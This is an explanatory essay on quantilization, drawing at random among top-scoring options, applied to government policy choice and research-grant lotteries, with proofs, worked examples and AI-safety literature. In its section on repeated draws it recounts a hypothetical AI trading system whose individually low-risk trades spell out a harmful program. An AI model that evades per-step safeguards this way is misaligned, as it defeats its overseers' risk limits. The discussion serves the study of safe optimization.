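# Choosing by lottery among acceptable proposals: quantilization as a rule for institutions

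## Why the top-ranked proposal can be the wrong one, and what a draw changes

Quantilization is a way of choosing among options when the score that ranks them is imperfect. The chooser sets a bar, say the top tenth by score, and picks at random among the options that clear it instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The idea comes from AI safety research. Several research funders award grants by nearly the same procedure, though they didn't take it from that research. Any organization that ranks proposals by a measure it doesn't fully trust could do the same.

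Suppose a government has 100 policy proposals and asks forecasters how each would change an index of national welfare over the next five years. The index counts income, employment and health, but not groundwater. Most of the proposals would raise the index by a point or two, or lower it slightly. The top-ranked proposal, with a forecast gain of 3 points, is a bill that lifts every limit on pumping from the country's main aquifer. Farms expand and hire, and the index rises by the full 3 points, but in the eighth year the wells run dry. If the index had included groundwater, the bill would have scored minus 5.

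The forecast in this case is a proxy: a score that ranks proposals in place of their true value, which is how good they are by everything the government cares about, measured or not. The hidden loss is the amount by which the proxy overstates true value, 8 points for the aquifer bill. Under the top-ranked rule, the government adopts whichever proposal has the highest proxy score, so it is certain to pass the aquifer bill. Emptying the aquifer causes both the bill's first place and its hidden loss, because it raises income and jobs while the index leaves out the lost water. A search for the highest score will tend to select whichever proposal sacrifices the most of something the index doesn't count.

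### Two reasons why winners disappoint

Random error alone can also make a winner disappoint, even when the index leaves nothing out. Suppose three proposals are all worth exactly zero, and each gets an unbiased forecast whose error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three forecasts will average 0.85. With 100 such proposals, it will average about 2.5. Because the proposals are equally good, the highest forecast is the one with the most favorable error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. Their Bayesian remedy is to move a forecast, before comparing it with results, toward what one would have expected of such a proposal without the forecast, and to move noisier forecasts further.

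That correction changes the numbers but, if all the forecasts are equally noisy, doesn't change the ranking. The top proposal is overrated but still has the highest expected value. Suppose true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one. The best score among 100 then averages about 3.5, half of it error, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8. A random pick from the ten best scores has an average true value of about 1.2. The draw reduces disappointment, since the average gap between score and true value also falls from 1.8 to 1.2, but it does so by choosing proposals that are worse on average, which loses nearly a third of the value.

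A minimum score doesn't get rid of the overrating either. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes how people systematically overvalue any uncertain prospect they accept because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. If the scores are equally reliable and their errors are pure noise, a draw lowers the expected quality of the chosen proposal and brings no benefit in return.

The aquifer bill illustrates a different failure, which falls under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. "Regressional" Goodhart is the random error just described. "Causal" and "adversarial" Goodhart involve somebody acting on the system, for instance an applicant who knows the formula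 and writes for it. The aquifer bill is a case of "extremal" Goodhart, in which selection for a high score pushes the choice into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. The paper gives two ways this can happen. People may have learned a simplified relation from ordinary cases, and the terms they dropped may grow large in extreme ones. Or the relation itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in any wind stronger than its design allows. In the government's past data, higher income probably did go with better lives, but those data came from policies that left the aquifer alone.

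How well a score tracks true value among the top-ranked proposals depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the discrepancy, assume that ξ doesn't depend on G, and look only at the proposals with the highest M. If both terms follow bell curves, the correlation between score and value among those proposals falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. If ξ follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, and its tail is thicker than G's, the correlation becomes negative, so the higher-scoring proposals in this top group tend to be worse.

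El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough limit on how selective an institution can safely be. Let ρ be the correlation between score and value across all proposals. With thick-tailed errors, choosing from a top-scoring share smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can backfire. A correlation of 0.9, which most institutions would be very happy with, gives a limit of 48 percent. A correlation of 0.99 gives 14 percent, and choosing from the top 1 percent requires 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their approximate limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one proposal in fifty billion. So a proxy with the same excellent overall correlation may be safe or dangerous to maximize, depending on rare cases that past data will hardly contain.

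The assumption that error is independent of value doesn't fit the aquifer bill, where more pumping raises the score and lowers the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When value and error both follow bell curves and value varies more than error does, linking the two changes little. The score becomes uninformative among the very top proposals, but expected true value keeps rising as the required score rises, a case they call benign. They also construct an example in which the largest errors fall on the proposals with the least value. In that example, raising the required score further and further drives expected true value down to zero, the lowest possible in the model. They add that neither the goal nor the discrepancy is observed in real settings, so a government can't be sure which case it is in.

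A draw reduces the risk of this extreme-value failure. If the government picks at random from its ten highest-scoring proposals, the aquifer bill passes with probability one in ten. If the other nine are ordinary proposals worth 2 points each, the average result is a gain of 1.3, compared with a certain loss of 5 under the top-ranked rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, makes the same point with the example of a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas optimizing the choice as hard as possible might select a bad one. This protection depends on bad proposals being rare. If five of the government's ten highest-scoring proposals conceal a loss like the aquifer bill's, the draw yields an average loss of 1.5, which is worse than adopting nothing.

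### From satisficing to grant lotteries

The idea of stopping short of the maximum predates quantilization. Herbert Simon called it satisficing, which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) traces to a 1956 paper and explains as reaching solutions that are acceptable instead of optimal. A satisficer needs a quality bar, the minimum score (or top share of proposals) that makes an option good enough. The bar doesn't determine which of the good-enough options to take. Because the aquifer bill ranks first, it clears any bar that another proposal clears, so a satisficing government may adopt it without breaking its rule.

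Jessica Taylor closed the gap in a 2015 paper by adding a random draw. *New paper*, an announcement by her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method as starting from a base distribution over possible actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. A q-quantilizer sorts this distribution by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and draws from what remains according to the original weights. For a government, the base distribution is roughly the set of proposals it has received, each with equal weight. With 100 proposals and q = 0.1, the draw is among the ten with the highest scores, which form the lottery pool. Setting q to 0.01 restores the top-ranked rule, and setting it to 1 ignores the scores.

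The parameter q controls selection pressure, which is how much more likely the rule makes an option than the base distribution does. A 0.1-quantilizer makes no option more than ten times as likely, so, as Taylor showed, its expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are bad. But it offers little protection unless the base distribution is already fairly safe, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such trusted distributions would come from. That question is difficult for an institution because its base distribution is whatever people chose to send in.

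Some AI safety researchers doubt the idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimize less strongly would impair its planning too much to be a good safety measure, because it would do so in harmless cases as much as in dangerous ones. The same objection applies to institutions. An institution would lose the third of the value from the noise example every time, whether or not there was a bad proposal at the top of the ranking.

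In 1998 Greenberg suggested that research funders drop review panels and draw lots among all qualified applicants, because reviewers rate most grant applications as worthy and can hardly separate those just above the funding line from those just below it. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a "modified lottery" in which peer review identifies the most meritorious proposals and a draw picks the winners among them. This is close to quantilization with the review score as proxy, but the reasoning is different. Fang and Casadevall argue that panels can't rank good proposals accurately and that bias affects their rankings, so a draw sacrifices little accuracy and removes some unfairness. Taylor's worry is the option that scores highest of all, which is a reason to use chance at the very top of the ranking rather than near the funding line, where the funders' argument applies.

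### Four forms of partial lottery

A partial lottery is any selection rule that combines assessment with a random draw. In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) sorted existing schemes by how much they leave to chance, and found no funder that had ever used a full lottery without review. Three of the forms below come from their classification. The other puts the draw before the review, and Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied it in a German funding line in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*.

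| Form | How it works | Fate of the highest-scoring proposal | Funders that have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw above a bar | Reviewers decide which proposals are fundable, and a draw among these picks every winner | Same chance as the rest of the pool | Health Research Council of New Zealand; British Academy |
| Tie-break | Reviewers rank the proposals, and a draw settles only ties at the funding line | Wins outright, unless it is part of such a tie | Swiss National Science Foundation; Research Council of Norway |
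| Draw with bypass | The best-rated proposals win directly, and the other fundable ones enter a draw | Wins outright | Volkswagen Foundation; Austrian Science Fund |
| Draw before assessment | A draw decides who may submit a full proposal, and reviewers then choose among those | Wins if the draw lets it in | German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education |

Only the draw above a bar is strictly a quantilizer. A tie-break would not have affected the aquifer bill, which won by a clear margin. Nor would a draw with bypass, which accepts the top-scoring proposals without a draw. Feliciani and colleagues explain that funders use the bypass so that excellent proposals don't lose through bad luck. That is sensible if the top scores are the most trustworthy, but if hidden losses are concentrated among the top-scoring proposals, the bypass exempts the proposals the draw was meant to guard against.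 The share of awards left to the draw in a "lottery with bypass" also varies, and might be a tenth at one funder and nine tenths at another.

A draw before assessment is harder to classify. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports that applicants to the German scheme sent in an outline of at most 1,500 characters, the funder checked it for eligibility, and a lottery then selected 500 of them to write full proposals for peer review. The aim was to save people work, but a draw of this kind also limits selection pressure. If the government draws ten of its 100 proposals at random and adopts the best-scoring of the ten, the aquifer bill passes only if it is drawn. Its chance is therefore one in ten, the same as in a draw from the top ten, and no other proposal can have a better chance. The average score is lower under the same limit,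 however. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten random proposals averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top ten averages about 1.7.

### Futarchy, and better forecasts of the wrong thing

Futarchy, a form of government devised by the economist Robin Hanson, would take the ranking of policies by forecast about as far as it can go. Citizens elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how each policy would affect it. Under the basic rule in Hanson's *Futarchy*, a policy becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare. The market compares expected welfare if the policy passes with expected welfare if it doesn't, for example through bets that the organizers call off, returning the stakes, when their condition isn't met. A market whose prices forecast the results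 of options and guide the choice among them is called a decision market. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) goes through thirty-three design issues before settling on a specific version.

Hanson's rule compares one proposal at a time with the status quo. The same markets could easily be used to rank 100 rival proposals and adopt the first, but that would be the top-ranked rule again with a better proxy. Good markets would reduce random error. They would not correct for the index's omission of groundwater, because traders earn money by predicting the index, and the index does rise if the aquifer bill passes. Hanson thinks gross domestic product may already be a good enough measure and that representatives could improve on it by adding things such as health, leisure and the environment. An index that included groundwater would have stopped the aquifer bill, but it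 would still omit something else, and the ranking would then favor proposals that use that up.

An institution may suspect that its measure omits something without knowing what. It can keep adopting the top-ranked proposal, or it can draw at random from the good ones and accept that it will often pass over the best. Would the draw protect it from the measure's failures, and how much would it lose by passing over the best?

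## What the quantilizer theorem guarantees and what it assumes

The quantilizer theorem has two parts. The first is Jessica Taylor's limit on expected harm, which is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The second is that, of all the rules that stay within this limit whatever the hidden losses are, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. Both proofs take only a few lines, and they show what an institution must assume before relying on the result.

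### The rule and the two proofs

D(a) is the weight of option a in the base distribution, U(a) is its proxy score and c(a) is its hidden loss. The weights add up to one, so the government's 100 equally weighted proposals each have a weight of 0.01. A q-quantilizer starts at the top of the ranking and gives each option the probability D(a)/q until the probabilities add up to one. The last option to receive any probability may get less than D(a)/q, and options below it get none. Tied options can be ranked in any order.

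*Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this theory first appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Building one is hard for an AI system because the set of possible actions is enormous. A funder with 100 applications can do it by ranking them in a spreadsheet and drawing at random from the top fraction.

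Both parts of the theorem depend on a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019). If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks option a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option. This follows from how the rule assigns probability.

To get the limit on losses, write the expected hidden loss of the draw as the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all options, and replace each Q(a) with D(a)/q, which is at least as large. As long as no hidden loss is negative, the replacement can't make the sum smaller. Therefore

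Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the base distribution's average hidden loss, h. The draw's expected hidden loss is then at most h/q, wherever in the ranking the losses lie, and it equals h/q when all of the loss lies inside the lottery pool. The draw's expected true value is therefore at least its average score minus h/q.

The other half of the theorem is that a q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that meets the same limit for every possible pattern of hidden losses. Let P be any such rule. If the loss is 1 on a single option a and 0 on all others, the inequality reduces to P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Any option could be the one with the loss, so this cap applies to all of them. A q-quantilizer gives the top-scoring option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next option, and so on until the probability runs out. This maximizes the expected score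 under the caps, because any other allocation could be improved by moving probability to a higher-scoring option that is still below its cap.

A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, considers this optimality result more important than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy. A chooser who knows only the average of the hidden losses in the base distribution can't do better than quantilize. This is a strong condition. A government that knows which of its bills affect groundwater should use that knowledge, and the theorem then no longer applies to it.

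The caps also limit where proposals may come from. An option outside the base distribution has a weight of zero, so its loss adds nothing to h, however large that loss is. If a committee merges two submitted bills into a compromise and adopts it, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 proposals have scores from 1 to 100, and the top-scoring one hides a loss of 1,000. The other 99 are worth their scores, so the average hidden loss h is 10. Choosing the top-scoring proposal nets 100 − 1,000 = −900. A random draw from the top ten (q = 0.1) has an average score of 95.5 and a one-in-ten chance of the loss, so it nets 95.5 − 100 = −4.5 on average. Its expected hidden loss of 100 equals the theorem's upper bound, h/q = 10/0.1.

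Drawing from a larger pool, the top 45, gives a better result. The average score is 78 and the expected loss falls to 1,000/45, or 22.2, for a net of about 55.8. Drawing from all 100 proposals gives an average score of 50.5 and an expected loss of 10, for a net of 40.5.

With m proposals in the pool, the average score is 100.5 − m/2 and the expected loss is 1,000/m. Each extra proposal lowers the average score by half a point. In a small pool it also reduces the expected loss by much more than that, but this reduction shrinks quickly as the pool grows. The net result, average score minus expected loss, is highest when m² = 2,000, at a pool of about 45. It is negative for any pool of ten or fewer, and any pool from 21 to 99 does better than a draw from all the proposals.

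All these results are averages over the draw. A government that draws once from the top 45 has a 1 in 45 chance of drawing a proposal worth −900, and otherwise gets one worth 77.5 on average. If −900 would ruin it, the chance of ruin matters more than the average. The theorem also bounds that chance. If c(a) is 1 for ruinous proposals and 0 for all others, the draw is at most 1/q times as likely to pick a ruinous proposal as the base distribution is.

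If the total hidden loss stays at 1,000 but is spread evenly over the top ten, the score overstates each of them by 100. The last column of the table shows the same total spread over the top 45.

| Proposals in the draw | Average score | Net result if the top one hides the whole loss | If the top 10 share it | If the top 45 share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 (no draw) | 100 | −900 | 0 | 77.8 |
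| Top 10 | 95.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 73.3 |
| Top 45 | 78 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| All 100 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

When the top ten share the hidden loss, a draw among them still nets −4.5, but the top-ranked rule now nets 0. The draw does worse because the other nine proposals have the same loss as the top one and lower scores. Drawing from the top 45 helps, because 35 of them have no hidden loss. If the loss is spread over all 45, the top-ranked rule beats every draw.

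The theorem holds in every cell of the table. It limits the harm from a draw, but it doesn't imply that a draw beats choosing the top-ranked proposal. For a draw to do better, the pool must contain enough proposals that are clearly less overrated than the top-ranked one.

### One policy or many grants

Most lotteries in use award many grants at once, which changes the calculation of selection pressure. Suppose n proposals with equal base weights compete for k awards. If the funder takes the top k, each of these proposals holds a randomly chosen award with probability 1/k. In a draw from all n, the probability would be 1/n. The selection pressure is therefore n/k, even though the funder followed the ranking strictly.

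If the funder draws its k winners from a pool of the top m, each member of the pool wins with probability k/m. Each member holds a randomly picked award with probability 1/m, so the selection pressure is n/m. The draw lowers the limit on the average hidden loss per award by a factor of m/k, from (n/k)h to (n/m)h.

For a government choosing one policy out of 100, a draw from the top ten cuts the pressure from 100 to 10. For a funder with 100 applications and 20 awards, a draw from the top 40 cuts it from 5 to 2.5. The funder also gains less in the worked example. Funding the top 20 outright nets 40.5 points per award and drawing 20 winners from the top 40 nets 55.5, a gain of 15, whereas the government went from −900 to −4.5. A funder with 45 awards would get 55.8 per award by funding the top 45 outright. This equals the best possible draw without using a lottery, because making many awards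 already spreads the funder's risk.

The average per award is the right measure if bad grants merely waste their share of the budget. If a single project could do far more harm, such as an experiment that releases a pathogen, the measure that matters is the probability that it is funded. If that project is among the top k, a strict ranking funds it for certain, and the draw funds it with probability k/m. A funder with twice as many fundable proposals as awards can therefore only halve the danger. For proposals that a bypass covers, the selection pressure is n/k again.

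### When a score can also be too low

The proof assumes that hidden losses are never negative, so a score may overstate a proposal's value but never understate it. Carey drops this condition and defines the true reward as the sum of an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the implicit part averages at least some amount, −h in the notation used here, over the base distribution. Carey reasons that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it by example. The best rule, meaning the one with the highest guaranteed performance, depends on how far a score can err in each direction.

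If losses can be of any size but no proposal is better than its score by more than b, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The guaranteed value is the draw's average score minus h/q and minus b(1 − q)/q. The last term is needed because hidden benefits outside the pool can offset losses inside it. In the worked example, suppose b is 10 and the average hidden loss is still 10. The 90 proposals outside the top ten could each have a hidden benefit of 10, which would allow another 900 of losses inside the pool and raise the worst expected loss of the draw from 100 to 190. Taylor raised a related worry that ordinary actions may have large good and large bad side effects that roughly cancel out, and that a quantilizer could keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones.

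The result reverses if losses have a limit and benefits don't. Carey proved that the best guarantee then comes from one of two extremes, maximizing the score or drawing from the whole base distribution. If no proposal can lose more than 1,000, a draw from all 100 still guarantees 40.5 on average, while the top-ranked rule guarantees −900. A draw from the top 45 guarantees only −922, because every proposal in that pool could lose 1,000 if enormous benefits elsewhere offset the losses. With a loss limit of 50, the top-ranked rule would guarantee 50 and be the best choice. With no limit on losses or benefits, only the draw from the whole base distribution guarantees anything.

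This affects which institutions the theorem can help. A policy can do far more damage than its score shows, as the aquifer bill did, and a government may think it unlikely that any bill on its list will exceed its forecast by a comparable amount. Quantilizing is best in roughly this case. Research grants look more like the opposite. A failed project loses about the money spent on it, and a few projects turn out to be worth many times what the reviewers expected. So except for hazardous research, the theorem gives funders little reason to draw lots, and they need other reasons, such as fairness or saved effort.

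Quantilizers can still do better than maximizers when the guarantee doesn't apply, as they did in Carey's simulated control tasks.

### How wide to make the pool

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a situation where a draw works. In it, most options have modest scores and small hidden losses. A smaller group has higher scores and losses that are still small, and a few options have the highest scores and very large losses. The pool has to be wide enough to include much of the middle group, but narrow enough that the modest options don't fill it.

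Armstrong's failure cases follow from this. If the pool is too wide, the draw is safe but picks mostly mediocre options. If it is too narrow, every option in it carries a large loss, as when the top ten shared the loss of 1,000. If a high score always requires a large loss, no width works, because the proxy itself is terrible.

Armstrong also considered setting the bar a fixed distance below the best score instead of at a fixed share of options. This makes a mediocre pool less likely but a uniformly bad one more likely. Institutions that set a minimum score have a similar problem, because the share of proposals above it changes from round to round, and the protection changes with it. If 40 of 100 proposals clear the bar one year and three of 100 the next, the selection pressure rises from 2.5 to 33 under the same rule.

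Some selection on a flawed score is usually better than none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes a proxy but is penalized for moving away from the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the true goal. A parameter λ sets the weight of the proxy relative to the penalty. Under their conditions, an agent without the penalty ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than with no optimization.

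Moderate selection also does best in the worked example, with a net result of 55.8 for the top 45, compared with 40.5 for no selection and −900 for the maximum. But Goldilocks' Law establishes only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, whereas an institution already has its proxy and needs a value for q.

The theorem suggests choosing q by estimating h and then maximizing the average score minus h/q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) argues for something close to this. It proposes basing q on a measured limit on how wrong the proxy is on ordinary options, rather than on a tolerated level of hidden loss, because a chooser can't easily say how much loss would be too much. The limit would be measured much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data they held back from training. The better the proxy does on the test, the harder the agent may optimize.

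With n evenly spaced scores from 1 to n, this recipe gives a pool of √(2nh) proposals, where h is the average hidden loss. For 100 proposals, the pool is 14 if h is 1, 45 if h is 10, and all 100 if h is 50 or more. If h is 10,000, the guarantee is far below zero even for a draw from all 100, and the institution should adopt nothing.

Moderate mistakes in estimating h do little damage. If h is really 10, an institution that believes it is 5 will draw from the top 32, and one that believes it is 20 will draw from the top 63. Each is guaranteed about 53, compared with 55.8 for the best pool. Large underestimates do more damage than large overestimates, so when in doubt it is better to make the pool too wide. An institution that believes h is 1 draws from the top 14 and is guaranteed only 22, whereas one that believes it is 100 draws from everything and is guaranteed 40.5.

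Estimating h is the hard part, because h is an average over everything people submit, while an institution normally sees results only for the proposals it adopted, which it chose for their high scores. To get a fair sample, it would have to carry out a few proposals from far down its list. A sample can also miss rare losses. If one proposal in 100 would cause a disaster, an audit of 50 proposals will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Harm can also appear too late for an audit to catch, and the aquifer bill would have passed any audit in its first seven years. The theorem also assumes the base distribution is fixed, but people who expect a lottery may submit different proposals, or more of them.

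An institution that knows more than h may be able to justify a narrower pool. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that whether raising the cutoff helps depends on how thick the tail of the error is compared with that of true value. h contains no information about this comparison. The theorem assumes the worst case, in which all of the loss is in the pool, so a pool chosen on that assumption will be too wide whenever the top scores are trustworthy.

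### Leaving out the very top

If the highest scores are the most suspect, the draw could exclude them. Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, suggested drawing between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or taking the option at the 99th without a draw. Either change looks excellent in the worked example, where a draw from ranks 2 to 45 nets 77.5 and taking the second-ranked proposal nets 99.

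These figures depend on knowing that the top-ranked proposal is the bad one, but the theorem assumes that nobody knows which one is bad. A draw from ranks 2 to 11 has an average score of 94.5. If the bad proposal is among them, the expected loss is 100, for a net result of −5.5. The ordinary draw from the top ten has a worst case of −4.5, so excluding the top proposal lowers the average score by one point without improving the guarantee. Taking the second-ranked proposal outright is much worse, with a worst case of 99 − 1,000 = −901.

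A chooser with better information about the proxy's errors may do well to exclude the highest-scoring options. A reply to Altair explains that the ordinary quantilizer is best when the chooser knows only the proxy's average error over the base distribution. If the proxy's reliability falls faster toward the top scores than that average implies, excluding the top can be optimal. Gillen derived a case in which the chooser has a probability distribution over each option's true value and a limit on how badly this distribution fits on average. The best rule there sometimes matches the quantilizer, but it drops the highest-scoring options when their estimates are too noisy.

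Someone who knows exactly how errors are distributed doesn't need the draw. They can compute the expected true value for each score and choose the option whose score has the highest. The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research program AI Safety Camp, includes an example in which the errors follow bell curves but some options have much noisier scores than others. A very high score is then mostly a sign that the option is one of the noisy ones, so its expected true value falls back toward the average of all options, below that of options with moderate scores.

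The report also has an example in which large errors come in several typical sizes. Expected value then rises and falls several times as the score goes up, and the team calls this curve a rollercoaster. An institution with such a score would have to avoid some middle ranges of scores as well as the top. According to the reply to Altair, small errors in beliefs about the distribution can greatly change which percentile is best. Most institutions know no more than a rough average of their errors, so the plain draw is safer for them.

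### Counting choice in bits

One critic objects that quantilizers are an old idea, because a q-quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer that must write down its strategy in at most log₂(1/q) bits. On this view, a draw from the top eighth corresponds to 3 bits of choice, and a draw from the top billionth to about 30.

If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that an optimizer can describe in n bits has a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q of about that size does at least as well. Conversely, about one in 2ⁿ random strategies belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a numbered list of random strategies will probably contain one within the first few times 2ⁿ entries, and an optimizer needs only slightly more than n bits to give its number. The quantilizer and the output-limited optimizer therefore perform about equally well, up to a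 constant number of bits. Researchers at MIRI had already decided that restricting an AI system's output wasn't a satisfactory safeguard, and the critic concludes that quantilizers aren't one either.

But the argument compares how well the two designs achieve their given goal, not their hidden losses. An optimizer with a short output picks one strategy with certainty, and that strategy may have almost no weight in a trustworthy base distribution, such as the things people ordinarily do. A quantilizer over that distribution would almost never pick it. Gillen accepts that −log q measures optimization power and regards using q to limit that power as the purpose of the design.

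The equivalence does hold for one rule that institutions can use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn 2022) describes a simple way to quantilize a system that generates text: sample several outputs and return the one with the highest score. A funder does the same if it draws ten of its 100 applications at random before assessment and funds the best of them. Choosing one out of ten takes 3.3 bits, and choosing the best of all 100 takes 6.6. Because an institution with a list this short never has many bits of choice, the objection matters less to it than to the designer of a powerful AI system. The objection matters more if applicants have already searched through thousands of versions of their proposals for the highest-scoring one.

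### Repeated draws

Governments adopt policies repeatedly, and the guarantee for a single draw doesn't automatically extend to a series. Taylor showed this with a game, played twice, in which a player names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth. If the player quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are in that range. Two draws from the base distribution both land there with probability 1/64, while the quantilizing player's numbers always do. The expected harm is therefore 64 times that of the base distribution, even though each draw on its own stays within the single-draw limit of 8 times.

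The player could instead treat the two games as one decision, rank all pairs of numbers by their sum and draw from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. One in eight of these pairs lies in the harmful range, so the expected harm is back to 8 times that of the base distribution. The average sum falls to 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate draws and 1 for the base distribution.

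Separate draws can be dangerous when some losses appear only in combination. If the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, the old limit still holds, because each loss is at most 1/q times its base value and so the total is too. But suppose one in ten submitted bills takes a moderate amount of water from the aquifer, and these bills make up the top tenth of the ranking every year. One of them does no lasting harm, but five in a row empty the aquifer. Five random draws from all submissions would do that once in 100,000 times, while five draws from the top tenth would do it every time. If the government instead ranked whole five-year packages and drew one from the top tenth, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

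Taylor also gave an extreme case to show that assuming the losses from separate decisions add up can be dangerous. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. A system that chose its trades to spell out a harmful program would look only twice as risky as the coin toss in any one minute. Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce this result, and asked whether some weaker assumption could permit separate draws while still ruling out such cases.

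Ranking whole sequences of choices soon becomes impractical, since choosing one of 100 proposals each year for five years allows ten billion sequences. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an efficient method for decisions in which each situation depends only on the previous one and the action taken there. The method assumes that the unknown losses take the form of a penalty in each period. Gillen suggests choosing one step at a time, with the probabilities for each choice depending on the choices already made, so that the whole series has the same distribution as a single draw over sequences. A legislature using this approach would change a bill's chances in the draw according to what it had already passed. A bill that takes water would need a smaller chance after four others like it had passed, even if nobody had yet noticed that water was the problem.

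## When a random choice is better than the best estimate

An institution that can put a probability on everything it is unsure about never needs to draw lots. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove this in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* for a funder who knows how the true quality of proposals and their review scores are jointly distributed. For any lottery, this funder has a fixed choice with an expected utility at least as high. This objection to quantilizing is more basic than the worry that it passes over good proposals, because it applies no matter how bad the score is.

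### Why a draw can't raise expected utility

Each possible choice has an expected utility given the reviews. A lottery's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by the lottery's probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The funder therefore does at least as well by taking the choice with the highest expected utility. This holds for any utility function, so risk aversion is not a reason to use a lottery. A government that strongly wants to avoid ruin can give ruin a very low utility and then take the proposal with the highest expected utility.

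In the earlier example of 100 proposals with scores from 1 to 100, one proposal hides a loss of 1,000. If the government thinks each is equally likely to be the bad one, each has an expected loss of 10. The top-ranked proposal is worth 90 on average, and a draw from the top 45 is worth 68. If the government instead gives the top-ranked proposal a 50 percent chance of being the bad one and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over the rest, the top-ranked proposal is worth −400 on average, the next one about 94, and the draw about 62. Whatever probabilities the government assigns, some single proposal will do at least as well on average as any draw. The quantilizer theorem avoids this result only because it assumes an average hidden loss without assigning probabilities to where that loss lies.

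The economist Charles Manski, who argues for random approvals by regulators, accepts the point. In *Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Diversification and Deterrence* (2013), he concludes that an agency that knows the average value of each group of similar applications should approve every application in the groups with a positive average and none in the others. This holds only if the approval rule doesn't affect who applies. He drops that condition when he argues that random approval can deter harmful applications.

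If several options tie for the highest expected utility, choosing among them at random neither raises nor lowers expected utility. The philosopher Jon Elster (1987, in *Taming Chance*) connects lotteries with such cases, where people have no reason to choose one option over another and might as well pick at random. He thinks people resist lotteries there because they are reluctant to admit that they have run out of reasons.

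### What changes in the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues doubt that funders have a probability model worth trusting, so they don't conclude that funders should stop drawing lots. Statistical models of reviewers' errors have done poorly in practice. Funders seldom find out which proposals were best, so they can't check a model's accuracy, and review scores are poor predictors of later success. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, because the chooser knows what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it.

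A funder that can't estimate how likely each proposal is to be the better one can still compare rules by their worst case. Suppose two proposals compete for one award and the funder has no idea which is better. In the worst case, any fixed rule has no chance of picking the better one, while a coin toss has a 50 percent chance whichever is better. Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a game against an opponent who knows the funder's chance of picking each proposal and then chooses the true ranking that gives the funder the worst result.

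A coin toss helps the funder only if the opponent acts before the coin lands. The toss still selects one proposal, which may be the wrong one, so it improves the worst expected result but not the worst actual result. The quantilizer's guarantee also applies only to the expected result.

### Approving a fraction of similar cases

Manski has worked out a rule for regulators who face many similar cases. Suppose an agency receives many applications that it can't tell apart. The average value of the proposed activities is somewhere between A, which is negative, and B, which is positive, and a rejected application is worth zero. The agency's regret is the value it loses by not making the best decision for the true average.

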